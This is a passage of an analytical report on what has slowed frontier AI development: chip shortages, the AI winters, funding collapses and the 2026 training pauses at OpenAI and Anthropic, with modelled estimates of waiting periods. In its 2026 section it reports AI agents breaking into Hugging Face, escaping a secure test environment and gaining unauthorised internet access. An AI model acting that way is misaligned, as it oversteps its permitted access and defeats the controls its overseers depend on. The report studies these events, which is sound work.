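Shortages also affect some research more than others. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused to give extra chips to the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. A shortage can hold back safety research while work on capability continues, which is the opposite of what most supporters of a slowdown want.

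### Did the frontier slow down?

The world's compute has grown more slowly since 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. But companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 in 2023 after the success of ChatGPT, so that year's growth rate is a poor guide to what would have happened without shortages. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

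Training runs are harder to track. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. In spring 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still the one for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing how much compute they used.

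GPT-5 fell below the earlier trend in training compute, using less than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and by that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that this would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and probably more, for about three months. According to the online note *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect explained that the company had already had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one was large enough.

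The shortage was only part of the reason. Reasoning training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose to concentrate on it. With twice as many chips, OpenAI might have scaled up pretraining as well and produced a better GPT-5, or it might have made the same choice. GPT-5 was still at the frontier when it came out, and the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at 14 points a year. The chip shortage may have delayed very large pretraining runs by a year or more without delaying capability gains by a similar amount.

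No bend in the capability trend can be attributed to a shortage, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose every frontier developer received a quarter fewer new chips in 2026 than it otherwise would have, the proportion by which analysts cut their forecast for Google. If compute would otherwise have tripled over the year, each developer would end the year with about a sixth less compute than expected. That is two months' growth, so in the compute-only model by Whitfill and colleagues, later capabilities would arrive up to two months late. Two months is about the smallest lasting delay the index could reveal after a year.

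The actual shock was probably smaller because the leading AI developers outbid everyone else. Much of its effect would appear only in models released in 2027.

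## Booms and collapses in funding

AI funding has collapsed twice, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods known as the AI winters. These are the closest thing to a test of how a funding collapse affects the pace of AI development, but they are a poor test because funders mostly gave up on research that did not lead to today's models.

### The cuts of the 1970s

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, doubted that AI was delivering what researchers had promised. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who was not an expert in the field, for a report. His report, published in 1973, supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain but attacked basic research in robotics and language.

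The report may have been more a justification for cuts than their cause. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council wanted grounds to withdraw money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the leading British centre. Agar's *What is science for?* also finds that the council steered the supposedly independent report.

*Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) describes how research there changed after 1973, when the university had a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Over the next decade the reorganised department worked mainly on cheaper subjects such as automated reasoning, and produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog. It had only four academic staff when a new government programme began in 1983. It then grew to 15 and took up robotics again, but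 by then British robotics had probably lost most of a decade.

In the United States, a 1969 law restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Its research agency, DARPA, supplied most of the country's AI funding and moved some of it out of robotics. DARPA also ended a speech-recognition programme after five years at $3 million a year, without paying for the planned second phase. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA's support for the three leading AI laboratories hardly fell when it began to demand more practical results. Haigh denies that there was an AI winter because membership of the main AI society nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. Membership measures interest rather than money or progress, but such fast growth shows that the field had not collapsed.

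The cuts mattered little in speech recognition, where the main obstacle was hardware. IBM continued the research and hired two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers in 1975. Their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 1984 IBM could handle a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. DARPA resumed large-scale funding that year, yet software that could take dictation at normal speaking speed did not reach personal computers until 1997. Its makers had started a new development effort in late 1993, when they realised that desktop machines would soon be fast enough. Eight more years of DARPA funding might have improved the methods but would not have made the computers much faster.

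### The bust of the late 1980s

The boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. In 1982, Japan began its Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers for reasoning. The United States responded in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, planned at $1 billion over ten years. Total US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986 and $274 million in 1988.

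The hardware business failed first. Several companies sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, until customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse to 1987. Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, the computer maker DEC said that two of them saved it over $40 million a year. But by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to look after its systems, a team few companies could afford.

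At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its project to build a driverless land vehicle and soon moved its computing effort towards numerical supercomputing. A DARPA budget line that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending ¥54 billion, or about $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. The government had planned for it to run about ten years and soon started another project. Although people often count it as part of the collapse, its failure had more to do with an expensive commitment to the wrong approach than with funding cuts.

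Neural network researchers had little AI funding to lose, since the leading textbooks ignored their work. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network, and *A brief history of AI* (2021) notes that many groups took it up during the second winter. Bell Labs paid for networks that read handwritten digits and designed special chips for them, and by 1996 its system was in commercial cheque-reading machines. IBM continued its statistical work on language without calling it AI. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in older approaches made room for these ideas. The bust may therefore have delayed driverless vehicles while doing little harm to the research that led to today's frontier models.

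### Money or hardware

That still leaves about 25 years between the backpropagation paper and the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton explained that computers had been thousands of times too slow and sets of labelled examples hundreds of times too small. A veteran of Thinking Machines, which built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, recalls in a Web of Stories interview that people tried neural networks on its machines, but that these were also thousands of times too slow.

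MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, about the size of a current frontier run, on the hardware of three different years. In today's money, the cost is $9 billion trillion for 1946, $12 billion for 2012 and about $105 million for 2026. If the price fell steadily between the first two dates, the run would still have cost around $100 trillion in 1990, nearly the world's annual output today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* reaches a similar result for 2012, when 16 million gaming chips could have done the run in three months and the chips alone would have cost about $5 billion. Before about 2010, no plausible research budget could have paid for a training run of that size.

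But the breakthrough that convinced the field needed far less. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming chips in under a week. At MIT FutureTech's 2012 price, the computing cost at most about $200. How much it would have cost earlier depends on how fast prices were falling. The table compares MIT FutureTech's average price decline from 1946 to 2012, about 1.5-fold a year, with the yearly doubling in computing power that *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives for the late 1990s.

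| Year | Cost if prices fell 1.5-fold a year | Cost if prices halved every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $2 million | $800 million |
| 1995 | $200,000 | $26 million |
| 2000 | $30,000 | $800,000 |
| 2005 | $4,000 | $25,000 |

A government could have paid for such a run by about 2000, and perhaps several years earlier. Researchers would first have needed many failed attempts, as well as something like the 1.2 million labelled images that AlexNet learned from. Still, a well-funded effort might have brought the breakthrough forward by five to ten years.

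Hooker (2020) makes the historical case for this in *The Hardware Lottery*. Most of the necessary methods existed decades before anyone could use them well, and specialised hardware for neural networks was no longer new by the end of the 1980s. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. The chips that finally worked came from the video-game industry, and Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that they could speed up training fifty-fold or more. At the rates in the table, ordinary price falls would take six to nine years to produce the same gain.

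The roboticist Moravec offers further evidence that money mattered. The computers that ran individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, although computing became much cheaper. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. If they had still been using $10 million machines, they would have had roughly a thousand times as much computing power, a level personal computers reached only around 2000.

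Yet total US funding was rising in the mid-1980s, so the trouble was partly that more researchers were sharing it. In a 1998 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec estimated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. He also thought special-purpose machines were a poor investment, because they took about five years to become usable and by then ordinary computers had caught up.

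Hanson (1998) objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that many researchers had chosen problems limited by knowledge rather than computing power, so faster machines would not necessarily have helped them. The success of language models counts against this, since they acquire much of that knowledge through computation on large amounts of text. But researchers and funders believed it at the time. Strategic Computing's planners assumed that existing approaches, such as expert systems, would work on a large scale once hardware improved. Doubling the program's budget would mostly have funded more work on those approaches. Steadier funding would have made deep learning arrive sooner only if some of it had gone to researchers whom the field considered wrong.

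### The downturn of 2022–23

Technology investors retreated again in 2022. Worldwide venture capital investment fell by more than a third that year and by more than a third again in 2023, according to the data company Crunchbase. The leading AI developers could still raise money. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic had taken about $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX months before FTX collapsed, but Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic within a year of the collapse.

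The downturn had no visible effect on frontier models. AI chip sales boomed in 2023, and packaging capacity limited them, not money. The effect on capability is harder to judge. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose slowly from March 2023 until reasoning models arrived, which is when a delayed effect of the downturn would have appeared. But the trend line starts that March with GPT-4, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with, and the growth in chip sales makes a shortage of money an unlikely explanation.

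### How much money there is now, and whose

Investment in AI has since grown much larger. Private investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That is about a thousand times what the federal government spent on AI research in 1988, before adjusting for inflation. Corporate investment worldwide doubled to $581.7 billion. Private investment in the United States was 23 times China's $12.4 billion, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023.

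The largest technology companies spend even more, though not all of it on AI. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta reported a combined capital spending of nearly $300 billion for 2025, and in early 2026 they told investors to expect around $500 billion that year.

These companies can pay for much of this from the profits of their other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them. OpenAI is expected to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, almost as much as its $50 billion compute budget. If research and training still take about half of that compute, OpenAI could stop all of that work and still need about $20 billion a year from investors or its reserves.

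### If the money stopped

A moderate fall in investment might not reduce the supply of chips at first. Demand for TSMC's most advanced production has far exceeded supply, so many buyers could drop out before a factory stood idle. Customers probably exaggerate their orders in a shortage, though, so the real excess demand is smaller than it appears. Prices would fall first, and chipmakers would also postpone new factories, as they did in 2023 and 2024. The resulting loss of compute would come two to four years later.

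A collapse in funding would take effect faster, but not immediately. Large data centres take about two years to build, so the sites due in the coming year are already well advanced, and their owners have ordered many of the chips. The table shows how far the world's AI compute would fall behind schedule if monthly deliveries continued as planned for twelve months after investors pulled out, then either stopped growing or stopped altogether. On that schedule, compute would have tripled every year.

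| Months after the collapse | Delay if deliveries stop growing | Delay if deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | None |
| 18 | 1 month | 6 months |
| 24 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 36 | 11 months | 24 months |

Developers also need months to turn chips into a finished model, so the first affected models would appear about a year and a half after the collapse. If deliveries merely stopped growing, the delay would take nearly three years to become large enough to show up reliably in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

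Individual developers could run into trouble much sooner. A company short of chips can limit its customers' use to protect research, but a company short of cash needs the revenue from those customers and will find research easier to cut. Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that past busts in AI hit research funding as well as commercial investment.

But the chips would remain, and other companies could rent them, probably at lower prices. Google, which is also a frontier developer, could use its profits to take some of them. A collapse that stopped both OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore delay the frontier by only the few months Google needed to catch up. Only a crisis deep enough to make Google's shareholders demand cuts too would slow the whole frontier for long.

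Investment could also level off without a crash. MIT FutureTech estimates that spending on compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2012, and that if frontier training budgets kept growing at recent rates, a single model would cost more than the world's annual output by 2040. That growth has to end unless AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast. With constant budgets, compute would grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. MIT FutureTech puts that rate at about 1.4-fold a year since 2012. If capability growth is proportional to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the frontier would then advance at a little under a third of its pace when compute triples every year.

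## Pauses and delays by AI companies

Companies can also slow down by choice. Until 2026, the well-known examples were decisions to hold back finished models. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training itself.

### Early restraint, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version for fear that people would mass-produce fake news with it. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a copy of the same size as the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI continued its research throughout, and in May 2020 it presented GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2.

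Anthropic finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, according to TIME. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started such a race. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it spent the next seven months testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 during those seven months, and Microsoft was using it in the Bing search engine by February.

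These delays only postponed releases, but they may still have slowed development a little, because a launch spurs rivals on. OpenAI asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up the industry, according to the model's system card, a report on its risks. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, so nobody knows how large the effect would have been.

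In March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded an AI company that year. No leading developer announced that it would comply. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4.

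Even full compliance with the letter might have changed little. Its threshold allowed developers behind OpenAI to keep catching up, and Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then because developers would have had no good use for the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling models that could.

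### What stopped in 2026

| Case | What stopped | What went on | How long | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April | General release | Use by Anthropic and selected organisations | Public got a newer frontier model in June | Release |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning and some work on its next model, Astra | Other research | Weeks | Development |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | Other research | About four weeks | Development |
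| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Use inside the company | Until its misuse filters improve | Release |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | Until it had stronger monitoring and controls | Indirect development delay |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and existing products | At least six weeks | Development |
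| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Research with older models | 14 days per model | Development |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company gave it to selected organisations first so they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

OpenAI's first pause had two causes. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, as Constantin (2026) reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Under the company's safety framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, not just before release. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave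 both reasons for slowing down and described plans to secure its research systems and monitor more of its models' written reasoning. The pause covered only part of the company's training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 26 September that agents had got out of a secure test environment again the previous weekend. A later Axios article, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), confirms that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the pause had ended by 23 October, when the company said it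 had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access. All these reports rest on OpenAI's own statements, but a company has little reason to invent a second escape that embarrasses it.

Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it had paused training too. Its best-known delay followed in November, when it put off pretraining its next model until January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). He wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

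News reports often confused this with a release delay, but the model that Anthropic delayed does not exist yet. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a finished model's release, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also refers to a release. Anthropic has separately paused general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Customers can still use the existing ones (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

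Some readers doubted that the November delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's repost of the announcement, suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be turning to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a deception. Outsiders now have a better chance of checking, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could compare the delay with the company's earlier plans.

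Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. The rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost Anthropic, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in cryptography.

### Looking for a trace

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood on 19 August to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The Epoch Capabilities Index recorded no new high between June and the end of August. The pauses can explain only the end of that gap, because developers would have trained any model due in July or early August before the pauses began. The index has also had longer gaps without any pause.

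The autumn releases don't suggest a long delay either. By October, outside researchers had tested Astra, under the name GPT-6 Astra, on the physics calculations in the benchmark TheoPhysEval. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within weeks of resuming its most advanced training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, despite the pauses it had disclosed in September. Any of these models might have come out earlier or been better without the pauses, but no one outside the companies knows the original schedules.

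Four weeks of lost progress would be about one point on the index, too little to detect. OpenAI also did not lead that index at the end of August, so its pause could not have delayed the frontier unless it had a better model in-house than Anthropic did.

The November delay is too recent to have had a visible effect. If Anthropic starts in January, the resulting model will probably not be released until well into 2027, and even a full six-week delay to the frontier would be very hard to detect.

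### Why a lone pause moves the frontier so little

The main reason is that the pauses stop only part of the work. Final training runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, about nine-tenths of its research can continue while pretraining is paused. Anthropic can also use the chips reserved for the run to do experiments, post-train existing models further or serve customers.

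The delayed run also benefits from whatever researchers learn in the meantime. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, six weeks of progress is equivalent to about 13% more compute. The chips that arrive during those weeks may add as much again. Anthropic's main permanent loss is the help that a model trained in November would have given its researchers. Lifland regards the delay as minor because it does not stop research.

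A short pause has little effect because it is partial. A pause that lasts longer than rivals need to catch up also has little effect, because one of them takes the lead.

Moving staff could have a more lasting effect. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Suppose those teams had 1,000 people and lost 150. If research output grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumed when estimating how much AI speeds up research, the teams would improve methods about 8% more slowly. If methods account for half of all progress, Anthropic would lose about two weeks of progress each year. The size of the teams is a guess, and the effect would be smaller if AI did more of the teams' work.

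The waiting period directly limits AI's contribution to development. 凤凰网科技 reports that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei thinks this is enough to prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends, but he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Limiting a model's use inside the company, as Anthropic also did in 2026, has a similar effect. Both measures could matter more than delaying pretraining if METR is right that AI assistance now accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up.

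### What rivals did next

A pause that barely slows frontier development could still be worthwhile if it changed what other companies or lawmakers did. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, but admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

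Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. If Anthropic's safety standards are too low, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a poor trade, particularly since a company in second place can also set an example.

The events of 2026 provide limited evidence that rivals can copy a safety practice quickly, at least when it takes them little time. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 12 September Altman had said OpenAI would match the promise. Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support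 for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman also accepted that putting safety first would have a downside.

There is no such evidence for pauses. OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's essay, and its own agents caused its second. The influence may even have run the other way, since Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down and urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. A frightening incident seems to have done more to stop training than any company's example.

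OpenAI responded to the November delay within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards that would tighten as models improve, and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither Lotz nor 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI delayed a training run to match Anthropic's. Less than a week has passed, so Google or OpenAI may still follow.

It is also too early to judge the effect on law. Amodei presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards rules that Congress should impose on everyone. According to Johnson, Amodei would rather block the training of models whose safeguards have not kept up than limit research compute, because blocking rewards companies for making their models safer. An executive who has accepted a delay may be more persuasive when asking for such a law, but House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had already called AI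 regulation a top priority in September, two months before the pretraining delay.

### Weaker promises

Companies had earlier promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

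Competition weakened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new policy the company would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on.

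Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run even though no public promise required it to. OpenAI still had a rule about Critical capabilities and slowed Astra when it thought the rule might apply, though the break-in gave it another reason. A written commitment is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will pause. It may be a better guide to how long the pause will last, because a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide alone when its safeguards are good enough.

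### The obstacles to stopping together

If all the leading American companies stopped completely for six weeks at the same time, that would delay the frontier by the full six weeks, because Chinese developers would need at least six or seven months to catch up. Even after a six-month halt, the American companies might still be ahead.

AI company employees petitioned for an international slowdown in July 2026, before their employers asked for something similar. In September, Amodei proposed three steps, starting with evaluators inside each company. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States would seek an understanding with China. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

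Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and courts usually condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even after seeing a rival do so, but companies may not promise one another that they will. Agreed pauses would delay the frontier more than unilateral ones, but they risk breaking the law.

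Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety and pacing. Constantin notes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers must show that the companies actually agreed, and similar public statements are not usually enough. But private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages, so company lawyers have reason to discourage even informal talks.

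Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Customers could still sue after a favourable answer, which is one reason to want legislation instead. Altman has said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. But OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for collective action by developers, along with government measures that change their incentives and help them coordinate.

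A joint slowdown would also need a common measure of capability, so that each company could tell whether the others were complying. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text and so falls as models improve. Developers can calculate it with little compute during pretraining, before they have a finished model to test. But much recent progress has come from post-training, which can make a model far better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would not capture much of that progress.

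## Forecasts of what waiting periods and compute limits would do

No government requires waiting periods or compute caps, and no group of developers has agreed to them. Anthropic announced its own experiment, a 14-day wait, only on 30 November 2026. The only evidence on how these measures would affect the whole industry therefore comes from modelling, and most published estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. Most of the group's estimates are small, even though it campaigns for a slowdown and might be tempted to overstate what pacing can achieve.

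### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The human workforce and the supply of compute come from outside the model. Compute grows on a fixed schedule, at about 180% a year, whatever happens to AI. The rest is a feedback loop:

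1. AI models take over a growing share of programming, so a company can set up experiments faster.
2. The number of experiments depends on both coding labour and compute. Extra labour makes up for missing compute only in part.
3. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. AI models gradually acquire this skill too.
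4. The experiments improve methods, though improvements get harder to find. Better methods and more training compute produce a more capable model, which speeds up the next round.

AI labour therefore raises the pace directly, which it can't do in the compute-only model by Whitfill and colleagues.

The AI Futures Project has several times changed the measure it uses to fit its forecasting model. At first it used METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an AI must be to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies and extrapolate from that.

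METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a bigger revision in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027. They define full automation roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

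The model's predictions for the present were far off, so it is a poor guide to dates. Its estimates of delay may be more reliable because they compare two runs of the same model, and many errors shift both runs in the same direction.

### What the model predicts

Lifland used the model to estimate the effects of the steps that Amodei announced or proposed on 30 November. A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026) published their own runs of the model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The estimate for a compute cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project. They call it a rough estimate of the delay to the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

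| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
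| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

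The two sets of figures for waiting periods agree more closely than they seem to, because Gould and Bostock measure the delay to superintelligence, the last milestone, and a waiting period causes more delay the longer it stays in force. If the lower end of Lifland's range belongs to the 60-day wait, that wait delays white-collar automation by about 106 days and superintelligence by 126. For a 14-day wait, the figures are 28 and 37 days. Both sets come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

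All these delays apply to the frontier only if every developer near the front follows the rule.

### Why a wait costs less than its length

A waiting period makes researchers work with the previous model for longer, but it doesn't stop research. Wang (2026) describes one such rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer files a digital fingerprint of a new model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days the developer's staff may use the model only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait. Wang decided against blocking it, partly because improved methods would accumulate and make the next training run a bigger jump.

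Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in 50 days with the new one, so the company loses 10 days. Over twelve such generations, research would become about nine times as fast and the company would lose 120 days in all, close to Gould and Bostock's 126. Larger steps lead to a similar total. If three generations each doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days per generation, or 90 days in all, for an eightfold speed-up.

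If the steps are small, the total delay is approximately

delay = W × ln(S)

W is the length of the wait, S is how many times faster research becomes while the rule is in force, and ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, a 37-day delay from a 14-day wait means research becomes about 14 times as fast on the way to superintelligence. The formula overstates the effect of long waits, which is why each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay in Gould and Bostock's 14-day case but only 2.1 in their 60-day case.

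Some critics have used simpler arithmetic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six model generations to get 84 days, and finds even that absurdly little. This calculation assumes that no progress happens during a wait, so 84 days is the upper limit for six generations. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 42 days.

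The pretraining delay slows research so little because it happens only once. Going six weeks without a model that makes research 20% faster would lose seven days of progress, and the later, better run would recover part of that. Lifland therefore considers the 14-day wait the more important of Anthropic's two steps, as long as the company keeps it up.

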